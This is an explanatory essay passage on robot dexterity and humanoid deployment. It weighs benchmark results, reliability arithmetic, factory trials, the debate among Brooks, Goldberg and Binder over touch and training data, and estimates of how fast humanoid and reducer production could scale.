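A company's model often scores lower when competing researchers test it than when the company does. *LM-X* (2026) compares a new model of that name with Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a predecessor of the models in the table. The researchers gave all three the same demonstrations for seven tasks, including inserting batteries and folding cloth, and ran 20 trials per task on four kinds of robot. LM-X succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time, GR00T 50.7 per cent and π0.5 36.4 per cent.

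With 140 trials per model, chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. But LM-X's developers had a reason to want it to win and knew best how to train it, so the other two models' low scores are not neutral measurements either. The test does show how much performance can drop when a model is moved to unfamiliar robots with a limited number of demonstrations, which is roughly the situation of an ordinary factory that buys such a model.

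Success also depends heavily on how much precision a task needs. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), two models each took a carrot out of a pot in all ten trials, but in stacking cubes, one succeeded nine times and the other six. An average over many tasks can therefore rise or fall with the share of easy ones.

Laboratories also measure speed differently than a factory would. *SOP* (2026), which describes a system for training robots while they work, reports the number of tasks the robots finish per hour but excludes the time people spend resetting the scene between attempts. This makes sense for comparing training methods, but a factory manager would want to count that time because the factory would have to pay workers to do the resetting.

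### Why 99 per cent may not be enough

Manual jobs usually consist of many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the whole job. If each step succeeds with probability p, and no failure can be repaired, a job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. A job of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time if the success rate per step is 99 per cent, and about 90 per cent of the time if it is 99.9 per cent. Building a complicated machine might take 1,000 steps. A robot with a success rate of 99.9 per cent per step would then complete the job only about 37 per cent of the time, and it would need 99.99 per cent per step to complete it about 90 per cent of the time.

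The formula underestimates the success rate of a robot that can recover from its mistakes. If the robot fails at 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, only 0.1 per cent of steps are left uncorrected, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Generalist describes GEN-1 setting down a badly held washer and picking it up again, or regrasping it with the other hand. Recovering from errors could matter as much as avoiding them, provided the robot can tell that something has gone wrong.

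High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Twenty perfect trials are compatible with a failure rate of 15 per cent. Showing that a robot succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time would take about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. Generalist's run of more than 1,800 packed blocks without human intervention comes fairly close, but a few of those blocks could have been badly packed.

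Experience with self-driving cars suggests that the last gains could be slow. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly. It was then very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. Factory robots have an advantage over cars because they can often stop and wait for help without endangering anyone. But a factory whose robots often wait for help falls short of the full automation that most growth estimates assume.

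### Robots in paid work in late 2026

The most detailed figures from a working factory come from ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. About a dozen Kuavo humanoid robots from Leju Robotics load and unload parts there. At first their hands couldn't hold the parts steadily, and engineers needed about 15,000 practice grasps to fix this. Oil on the floor, changing light and people walking past also caused errors that had not appeared in the laboratory. After a year, the robots had handled more than 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98 per cent, according to City News Service.

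A Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds to complete a loading cycle, while a skilled worker needs about 15, so the robot would have to work for about 20 hours to match one eight-hour shift. The total output of 60,000 parts is also small. If each part takes one cycle, a skilled worker could have loaded them all in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks. If the success rate is 98 per cent per cycle, each robot fails about twice an hour. Fifteen robots running together would produce a failure about every two minutes, and a person would have to deal with any that the robots could not correct.

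In the United States, Figure's humanoids worked for eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg and took part in more than 30,000 production cycles, as La Opinión reports in *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. This is good evidence that humanoids can keep working on a real production line, but weaker evidence of how well they work, since a count of cycles doesn't measure how much of each car the robots handled or how often people helped them. Amin and colleagues give a similar example from Physical Intelligence, whose robots have assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging.

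Other manufacturers are at an earlier stage. At Volvo's plant in Ghent, workers are using demonstrations to teach a wheeled humanoid called AEON to put components into two fixtures, according to Dnistran's *Volvo Is Bringing Humanoid Robots Into Its Factories*. Volvo plans a larger pilot in the first half of 2027 and production work from mid-year. AEON has already begun some production tasks at BMW's factory in Leipzig. eWeek's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot* notes that Volvo has published no figures for completed tasks, downtime or operating costs. It also reports that AEON can carry 15 kilograms briefly but only 8 continuously, which matters over a full shift.

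Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in California in 2026 and may ship some to customers in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Tesla is keeping the first units for tests and data collection. La Opinión reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, still considers reliability a central obstacle. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit carries plastic storage boxes in warehouses. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

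Nearly all these jobs involve picking things up and putting them somewhere else. Lee argues that a cheaper, sturdier machine can often do 90 per cent of such a job if a person places the box of parts beside it, so that the machine doesn't have to walk. Humanoids will have to compete with that arrangement as well as with human workers. Companies that want a learned system for other tasks usually have to train it themselves. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting customers control their own robots with its latest models. The service includes tools for uploading data and adapting a model to a particular job.

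More skilled factory work seems further off. City News Service reports that humanoids are unlikely to take over wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car factories for at least another eight years. They could do so sooner, given that Generalist's scores rose from 64 to 99 per cent in five months. But robots that build other robots would have to install wiring and finish metal parts. The humanoids now in factories mostly bring parts to the machines and people that do such work.

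## Why do some roboticists expect dexterity to take much longer?

Many roboticists think humanoids will take much longer to replace factory workers or perform surgery than the few years some technology leaders expect. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says it won't happen even within ten years.

Brooks thinks the way companies now train humanoids can't produce dexterity, however much they spend on it. He has built humanoids since 1992, and his former company sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

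### Moravec's paradox

Tasks that people find easy are often the hardest to automate. Roboticists call this *Moravec's paradox*, after the computer scientist Hans Moravec. In the late 1980s, he and others noticed that computers did well on intelligence tests but failed at simple physical tasks (Fortune, *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, 2025). Posa writes in *Physical Learning for Robotics* (2025) that robots still can't match a toddler's dexterity.

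Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives a plausible explanation. Our ancestors handled objects every day and rarely did mathematics, so evolution made picking up a glass feel effortless. People also can't put the skill into words, so a model trained on text from the web learns little about how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan.

If this is right, the paradox is mostly about missing data, and it should weaken as companies record more physical work. Brooks thinks these recordings leave out the most important part. The paradox can't settle that disagreement, because it describes what has been easy to automate so far and doesn't predict when that will change. But it is a good reason not to expect an AI to be dexterous just because it is excellent at mathematics.

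### What fingertips feel

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks writes that companies want humanoids that can take over human jobs without changes to the jobs, which requires hands about as good as human ones. Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids mainly on videos of people working. Brooks objects that a video records how a hand moves but not what the hand feels.

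His main illustration comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. When she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long to light one. Healthy hands have about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Some of the nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons add information about force.

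The experiment shows how much people rely on touch, but it is weaker evidence about machines. The woman had used sensitive fingertips all her life and had no time to adapt to numbness, yet she still lit the match. A robot that never had touch might learn to use other information from the start. One reader of the essay suggested infrared, ultrasound and motion sensors, and Brooks replied that he was only arguing against relying on ordinary cameras.

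Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He added that people need touch to reach into a bag without looking, recognise the objects inside and pull out the right one. This is his most convincing example, since a camera can't help much when its view is blocked. Repair work often involves something similar, as when a mechanic feels for a bolt behind a pipe.

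### Robots that judge force by eye

Brooks's essay cites fifteen household tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson had just proposed as a "Humanoid Olympics." Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, robots from Physical Intelligence had done 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. They used a key, spread peanut butter and washed a greasy pan, all without force sensors. A wrist camera shows the rubber fingertips bending and the bread squashing under the knife, and the model can infer the force from those images.

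Holson had thought the key and peanut butter tasks would require force sensing, but he now says he "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on vision. He used to expect home robots in 15 years at the earliest and now says at least six. Brooks had cited Holson's tasks to support his own argument, so the result counts against the claim that cameras alone are useless for delicate work.

Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52 per cent, after collecting new demonstrations for each task (under nine hours for most of them). This result doesn't show that cameras are enough for reliable work. Holson suspects that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robots fail. In his experience, each step towards more general skill seems to take about ten times as much data. He also says nobody yet knows how a robot without touch could find keys in a pocket.

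Brooks had named two of the tasks. The robot cleaned peanut butter off its own fingers, but it couldn't turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up. Its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, a problem that better training would not have fixed.

### Whether learning needs well-chosen inputs

Supporters of learning from video often point to speech recognition, image recognition and language models, where learning from data outperformed decades of careful engineering. Brooks accepts this but argues that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form that already contained the right information.

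Brooks concludes that companies don't yet know what data they should be collecting for robot dexterity. People can't record touch, store it and play it back to someone else in the way they can with sound, images and language. Speech recognition engineers cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separate each frame into frequency bands. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who had already worked out what a listener needs to understand speech. The networks that transformed image recognition in 2012 detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, a design inspired by studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as a sequence of word fragments, about 50,000 different ones for English, and writing itself is a very old technology for storing language.

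The computer scientist Rich Sutton draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that methods that use more computation and data keep overtaking methods that build in human knowledge, so engineers should build in as little as possible. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that language models are an awkward case for him too. Many researchers had expected that a machine would need experience of the world to use language well, and Brooks admits that the success of these models surprised him. Perhaps robots will likewise manage without a sense that people find essential. But the analogy is imperfect, because a language model trains on the same kind of text it has to produce, whereas a video of a hand doesn't record the forces that a robot has to apply.

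The wrist camera is consistent with both accounts. It makes a separate touch sensor unnecessary for some tasks, but that is because engineers placed it where it can see soft fingers bend, which is the kind of well-chosen input Brooks means. Other researchers are recording touch directly. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand to a person's glove, about ten centimetres from the real hand. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the wearer can feel some of the forces through its joints.

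Brooks also argues that companies are teaching robots the wrong thing, as well as using the wrong data. Most systems learn to choose each action from the current sensor readings, whereas people often seem to follow a plan for the whole job and use touch to adjust it as they go. This objection is somewhat weaker now that newer models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.7, do some planning, but π0.7 doesn't use touch to adjust its plans.

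### Walking robots that fall

The essay also argues that large walking robots are dangerous to stand near. People store energy in their tendons and release it in the next step, whereas most humanoids keep their balance with stiff bodies and powerful motors. If a robot falls while its motors are correcting its balance, its legs can swing fast enough to injure someone badly.

Small humanoids feel safe, but the danger rises steeply with size. A robot twice as tall, wide and deep weighs eight times as much, and Brooks calculates that it must use at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance. If it topples over, it releases 16 times as much energy, because the heavier body also falls twice as far. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

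An emergency stop doesn't make a balancing robot safe, because the robot may collapse when it loses power. A reader who appears to work for Agility Robotics replied that manufacturers can keep robots and people in separate areas, as they have long done with industrial arms. The reader added that Agility expects to have a robot safe enough to work beside people within 24 months. Brooks doubted that timeline. Holson suggests putting the robot's arms and head on a wheeled base.

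Robot falls matter much more for elder care than for industry that might replicate itself. In a factory without workers, a falling robot could break equipment but would not injure anyone, and most of the robots would not need legs.

### Brooks's forecast and his scorecards

Brooks's main forecast in the essay is that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, or after September 2035. He thinks researchers still have to produce solid laboratory demonstrations and then spend years turning them into products. He calls it pure fantasy that humanoids will do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, "any time within decades."

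Brooks does expect plenty of robots called humanoids within fifteen years. He thinks they will have wheels instead of feet, and one, two or three arms. Some will have five-fingered hands, but many will have simple grippers or suction cups, and they may have cameras in their hands. Different models will do different jobs. So he could be right to doubt today's humanoids even if robots take over much factory work.

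In his annual update, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeats a forecast that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" over the decade to 2036. He adds that it may still improve markedly, because he considers it below even that level now. He is confident that companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching the wrong thing, but less sure of a separate argument that learning itself may be the wrong approach. By his account, suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles over eight years, while hands with jointed fingers have progressed very slowly.

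In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, an update from mid-2026, Brooks keeps his 2018 prediction that dexterous robot hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 ("I hope!"). He also reports no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, which he had thought in 2018 might come as early as 2025.

Brooks says that his predictions have been slightly too optimistic overall, which supports his caution. But he scores them himself, and many predict only that something won't happen before a certain year, so slower progress than he expected can't prove them wrong. He admits to missing one very fast expansion, in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which rose from a total of 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 by the start of 2026.

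### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's doubts are more about the amount of data than the kind. He gets his figure of 100,000 years by calculating how long a person would take to read and view a large model's training data. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 13 trillion words in that time. The largest robot dataset he knew of in 2025 held about one year of data.

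Goldberg remarks that at this rate a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. The figure illustrates the size of the gap rather than a forecast, since many robots can record at once. Filling the gap by teleoperation would take about 877 million hours, or one year's work for some 440,000 full-time operators. At $20 an hour, their wages would be roughly $18 billion, and the robots would cost extra. The project would be very large but possible. Variety would be the bigger difficulty, because a robot that only repeated one task, such as folding the same towel, would learn little about others, such as wiring.

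The gap has also narrowed since then, if Generalist's recordings of people's hands count as robot data. The company's 57 years of data would have to double about eleven times to reach 100,000 years. That would take eleven years if the total doubled every year, and five and a half if it doubled every six months. But nobody knows whether 100,000 years is the right target. Goldberg suspects that robots will need more data than language models because physical work is more complex. Physical Intelligence expects to need much less for each new task, because a robot that has learned a varied set of basic skills can reuse them. In the company's test, a model trained on images and text but without general robot training completed none of the Olympics tasks.

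Goldberg considers three other sources of data:

- **Simulation** is unreliable for handling objects because of the reality gap. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
- **Internet video** is plentiful, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube alone. But it is flat, and he doubts that researchers will soon be able to recover precise finger movements in three dimensions from it.
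- **Working robots** can record data while they earn money. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels.

Video may prove more useful than he expected, since Figure's humanoid did far better in unfamiliar homes with data on human behaviour than without it. Working robots produce more precise data than internet video, but the data cover a narrower range of tasks. Ambi's machines, for example, collect plenty of data on handling parcels but none on handling bolts.

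Goldberg would therefore start with a narrow job and move on to similar ones. To make the first robots good enough to sell, he would combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering," which uses separate programs to locate the object, plan a path and control the arm. Engineers can test and fix each program separately. Even so, Ambi's machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people help out.

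Roboticists disagree about how long such engineering will matter. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate in which six roboticists argued over whether "data will solve robotics and automation." Goldberg believes that learning from data will eventually win, so he disagrees with its supporters mainly about timing.

### Hands, batteries and wear

Binder thinks the problem is control, and writes that "hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation." The evidence for this is strong in the case of arms. Industrial arms have been more precise and more powerful than human arms for over half a century, and they are durable. One robot made by Brooks's former company ran in an Oregon factory for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break.

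The evidence for hands is much weaker. Binder calls robot hands "already fairly good." Brooks says that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and that the usual robot hand is still two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because a hand can work well in a laboratory and still wear out quickly in a factory. Neither Binder nor Brooks gives figures for how long particular hands last, which may be the most important missing measurement for robots meant to replace factory workers.

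Holson says that touch sensors are far worse than cameras, as well as more expensive and more delicate. No robot hand has close to the 17,000 touch sensors in a human hand, although a robot may not need that many.

Makers can reduce the danger of a walking robot falling by building it lighter, but light robots can't carry much. Brooks also says that humanoids run for minutes rather than hours on a battery and can't recharge themselves, though he gives no measurements. If a robot had to charge for an hour after every hour of work, a factory would need two robots for each job. The factory could avoid needing most of the extra robots by swapping batteries or plugging in the robots that stay in one place.

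Robots also need repairs, which people currently do. The work is varied and often happens in cramped, hidden spaces. If robots couldn't do it, an industry of robots would still depend on people.

### What remote control and prosthetic hooks prove

Binder supports his claim about hardware with examples of work in which people controlled the devices. Since the late 1940s, operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material. Others have built underwater structures with remotely controlled submersibles or performed surgery through robots. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work through such crude devices, Binder argues, an AI with equally good control could do it too.

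These cases differ in how much the person can feel. The manipulators in early radiation laboratories connected the operator's handles mechanically to the gripper, so the operator could feel some of the resistance. Someone who opens a hook by pulling a cable with the shoulder can feel its tension. Surgery is better evidence for Binder, because most surgical robots have given the surgeon little or no sense of force. Surgeons judge how hard they are pulling by watching the tissue stretch, much as Physical Intelligence's robots watch the bread.

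But all these people learned what objects are like with their own hands, or through years of practice with whatever hands they had. A surgeon who sees tissue stretch already knows roughly what it would feel like. A robot has to learn the connection between sight and force from data, and Brooks doubts that video alone is enough. So remote work supports Binder's view of the hardware for the jobs people have done this way, but it doesn't show that a machine can learn to do them.

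Those jobs also do not cover all manual work. Organisations used remote control where a person could not go, and often prepared the tools and the workplace for it. Some of the work was slow. That matters less for a robot that can work around the clock, since at a quarter of human speed for all 168 hours of the week it does about as much as a person working 42 hours. Slowness matters more for welding, gluing or catching a part before it falls, where physical processes determine how fast the work must be done.

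Binder's other answer is to change the work. People grip a drill because they have hands, but a factory can bolt the drill to a robot arm. Brooks gives an example of such a change, though he isn't arguing for Binder's view. Companies that ship goods have switched to soft packaging that suction cups can hold, and suction now handles these packages faster than any other method. In his January scorecard, Brooks suggests that the "new dexterity may turn out to be special purpose."

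Many jobs can be redesigned so that they don't require human-level hands, but somebody has to redesign each one. That work is expensive today, which is why small factories still load so many machines by hand. It would become cheap if AI could do the engineering, as Binder assumes. Dexterity would be harder to avoid in repairing old equipment or connecting pipes in an existing building, because the robot would have to deal with whatever was already there.

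### What driverless cars show

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks uses driverless cars to show how slowly machines move from a demonstration to wide use. He heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. He rode in one of Google's driverless cars in 2012, and by August 2026 Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. He thinks a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy.

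The cars also still depend on people. Brooks counts three groups of workers behind Waymo's service. One answers passengers, another gives guidance when a car's software can't determine what to do, and the third, made up of gig workers, deals with problems such as a door left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to the company. The cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at once that replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Robots in a factory could also fail together, for example after a change in lighting that affects all of them, with few people there to help.

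It is hard to predict from this history when dexterous robots will arrive, because the length of the wait depends on the starting date chosen. Holson could first buy a ride in a Waymo in 2024, which was 37 years after 1987 but only 15 years after 2009, when Google's cars were already on the road. The longer period includes decades before modern neural networks existed. Cars also have to be safe among strangers from their first day, whereas a factory can put a fence around a robot and let it drop a few parts. But the robot's task is harder in another way, because it has to touch things in thousands of different ways, while a car only has to avoid them. The history is better evidence that reliability takes much longer than a good demonstration suggests.

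### Which observations would favour each side

Brooks and Binder are partly answering different questions. When a reader asked whether slow humanoids might still be useful, Brooks replied that his point was that "the current approaches won't be able to learn to do the tasks," not that they would be slow. Binder assumes an AI that can already do all human cognitive work, and asks what it could do with machines. Both could be right if today's methods fail and a far more capable AI arrives in, say, 2045.

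The main disagreement is over whether an AI that could do every remote job would also be dexterous. Binder argues that it would have the abilities needed to run a robot, because those jobs require real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. This depends on which jobs count. If they include operating a robot from a distance, the conclusion nearly follows, but the argument then assumes the ability in dispute, and such an AI might arrive later than one that can do office work. If they include only office work, Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that the AI could also control a robot well. An AI that excelled at research might still solve the problem by designing better simulators and touch sensors, though it would need physical tests to check them.

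One useful experiment would be to have the same robots do the same factory jobs, such as wiring a cabinet or replacing a worn bearing, first under the control of skilled human operators and then under a learned model. If both failed, the hardware would be at fault, and Binder would be wrong about those jobs. If the operators succeeded with cameras alone and the model failed, the result would support both Binder's view of the hardware and Brooks's doubts about current training. Repeating the test with force feedback would show how much touch adds.

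Brooks's position would gain support if models trained on vision stopped improving at contact-heavy work despite ten times as much data, then improved sharply once engineers added touch. It would lose support if those models learned new assembly and repair jobs from a few hours of demonstrations and did them reliably in unfamiliar factories. A profitable humanoid doing dexterous work before September 2035 would refute his main forecast. But people would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a humanoid and as minimal dexterity, because Brooks expects people to start calling machines with wheels and suction cups humanoids.

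## How quickly could factories turn out robots?

If engineers build a robot that can do most manual jobs, people will still have to run the factories that make it until there are enough robots to take over. Denain and Rivière think that three years of all-out effort might raise output to between 1.5 million and 10 million humanoids a year. Benjamin Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, thinks a billion a year might be possible within five years. Lee, in his conversation with Cotra, expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or more robots in use.

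### Output and prices in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type factories made in 2025, and how quickly yearly output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
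| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this very speculative, because the trend started from tiny numbers and few buyers wanted the robots as workers. The ten-month figure for quadrupeds is more reliable, because companies already buy those robots for inspection and security. The humanoid trend is still some evidence of how fast output can grow, because manufacturers achieved it without highly automated production lines, which they could add if demand justified the expense.

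Humanoid output has kept growing almost as fast since then. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about 3.1 times the 2025 total, or a doubling every seven months. Makers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

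Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one estimate of 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a still higher figure from a Chinese industry committee. Some of the gap comes from counting different things. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, produced more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 but delivered only about 5,500, and neither number includes its two-armed wheeled robots.

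The Chinese company PrimeBOT completed 5,000 robots in two weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. That pace equals 130,000 a year, about twice the whole industry's rate of humanoid shipments in the third quarter, by Counterpoint's count. PrimeBOT's robots start at about $3,000 and are meant for homes, shops and classrooms. Their production is evidence that factories can make simple robot bodies quickly, but not that they could make capable workers at the same speed.

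Most humanoids still do little industrial work. By Counterpoint Research's count, more than 60 per cent in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that guide or serve visitors in places such as theme parks.

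Humanoid robot prices have fallen, though by less than the average price has, because the average also reflects a shift to smaller models. Unitree's average price for a humanoid dropped from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025 (eWeek, *Humanoid Robots Go Public*). But the company sold only five humanoids in 2023, all full-size (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*). Its main product since then has been the G1, which is 127 centimetres tall, weighs 35 kilograms and starts at $13,500 (*Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире*, 2026). The price of a single model is a better comparison: in June 2026, Unitree cut the starting price of its smaller R1 by a quarter, to 29,900 yuan, or about $4,300 (Xinhua, *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable*, 2026).

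### What happened when demand suddenly rose

A robot that could replace manual workers cheaply would have almost unlimited buyers. To estimate how manufacturers might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at wars, when governments suddenly wanted far more of some complicated product. The table gives the factor by which yearly production grew before and after each shock. The last column divides the second factor by the first.

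| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
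| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which covers the planes, tanks and shells but not rubber or drones. They suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, and multiplying it by 1.4 and 2.2 gives 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth would raise annual output from 200,000 to between 9 and 34 million, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

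The assumed starting point still looks reasonable. Makers were shipping about 64,000 humanoids a year in the third quarter of 2026, so shipments would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

The growth rates are harder to accept. The method applies a wartime acceleration to an industry that is already growing very quickly, so the resulting rate of 5.5-fold a year is faster than any in the table. If humanoid output instead grew as fast as American fighter production did, it would reach about 4.4 million a year by the end of 2030. It would reach 18 million at the rate for American tanks, and only about 1 million at the rate for artillery shells.

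It is also unclear whether war is a good guide. Robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than tanks, so companies would have stronger reasons to remove every obstacle. But wartime governments could order car makers to switch to weapons. Even with that authority and plenty of money, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry.

### Building the plants

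Denain and Rivière's other method is to count what a much larger robot industry would need. A big increase in production would have to wait for new factories. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot plant in China if money is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more. The Chinese figure matters most for now, because Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

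Western companies could save time by converting car plants, a job Denain and Rivière expect to take 6 to 10 months. Tesla's Optimus line in Fremont, California, is such a conversion. Tesla made the last cars on the old line in early May 2026 and announced the first robots from the new one in October, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Clearing out the old line took 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

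Starting a production line is much easier than running it at full speed. Tesla designed the Fremont line for a million robots a year but has not disclosed how many it has made. Musk told investors that output would rise slowly at first, and he is aiming for 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 (ETV Bharat, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week*, 2026). Even if Tesla meets that target, about 20 months will have passed since the last cars left the line.

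Factory space probably would not be a lasting obstacle. Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot factory in the United States is meant to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume it could really make about 6,000, or 0.09 per square foot, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build them.

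The number of people needed to run the plants is less certain. Denain and Rivière suggest 40,000 to 120,000, based on battery and car factories. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its one small factory, and staffing the plants at the same density would take nearly 800,000. Large plants should need fewer people per robot, but nobody has run a humanoid robot factory on that scale. Agility's factory makes at most about 500 robots a year so far.

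### The parts that would run out first

Most robot parts are plentiful. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. Bearings, batteries and wiring are similarly abundant. The shortage would be in *precision reducers*, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints.

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, while a robot's joint has to move slowly and lift a heavy limb. A reducer trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 50 to 1, a motor running at 3,000 turns a minute drives the joint at 60 turns a minute, with almost 50 times the torque. The gears must also fit together closely, because a tenth of a degree of play in a shoulder gear means a hand 70 centimetres away can shift by more than a millimetre.

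The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs 6 planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs. Factories worldwide make about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. Each humanoid also needs 4 cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. World output of those is about 2 million a year, also enough for 500,000 humanoids. Output of strain wave gears, which fit into tight spaces such as wrists and fingers, is enough for about a million.

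That ceiling is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025 and ten times Counterpoint's forecast for 2026. The real limit is lower, because the calculation assumes that every reducer in the world goes into humanoids, and industrial arms and quadrupeds need them too. Tesla's target of 20,000 robots a week is about a million a year. If Optimus used as many planetary reducers as the robot in the parts list, Tesla alone would need twice the world's present output.

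Makers can expand production of reducers much more easily than that of computer chips, because reducers need accuracy to within micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. If output has already doubled by the time the surge begins, it would have to multiply by 1.7 to 2.5 each year for three years to reach that level. Wartime production of tanks, planes and shells grew at rates that make this believable.

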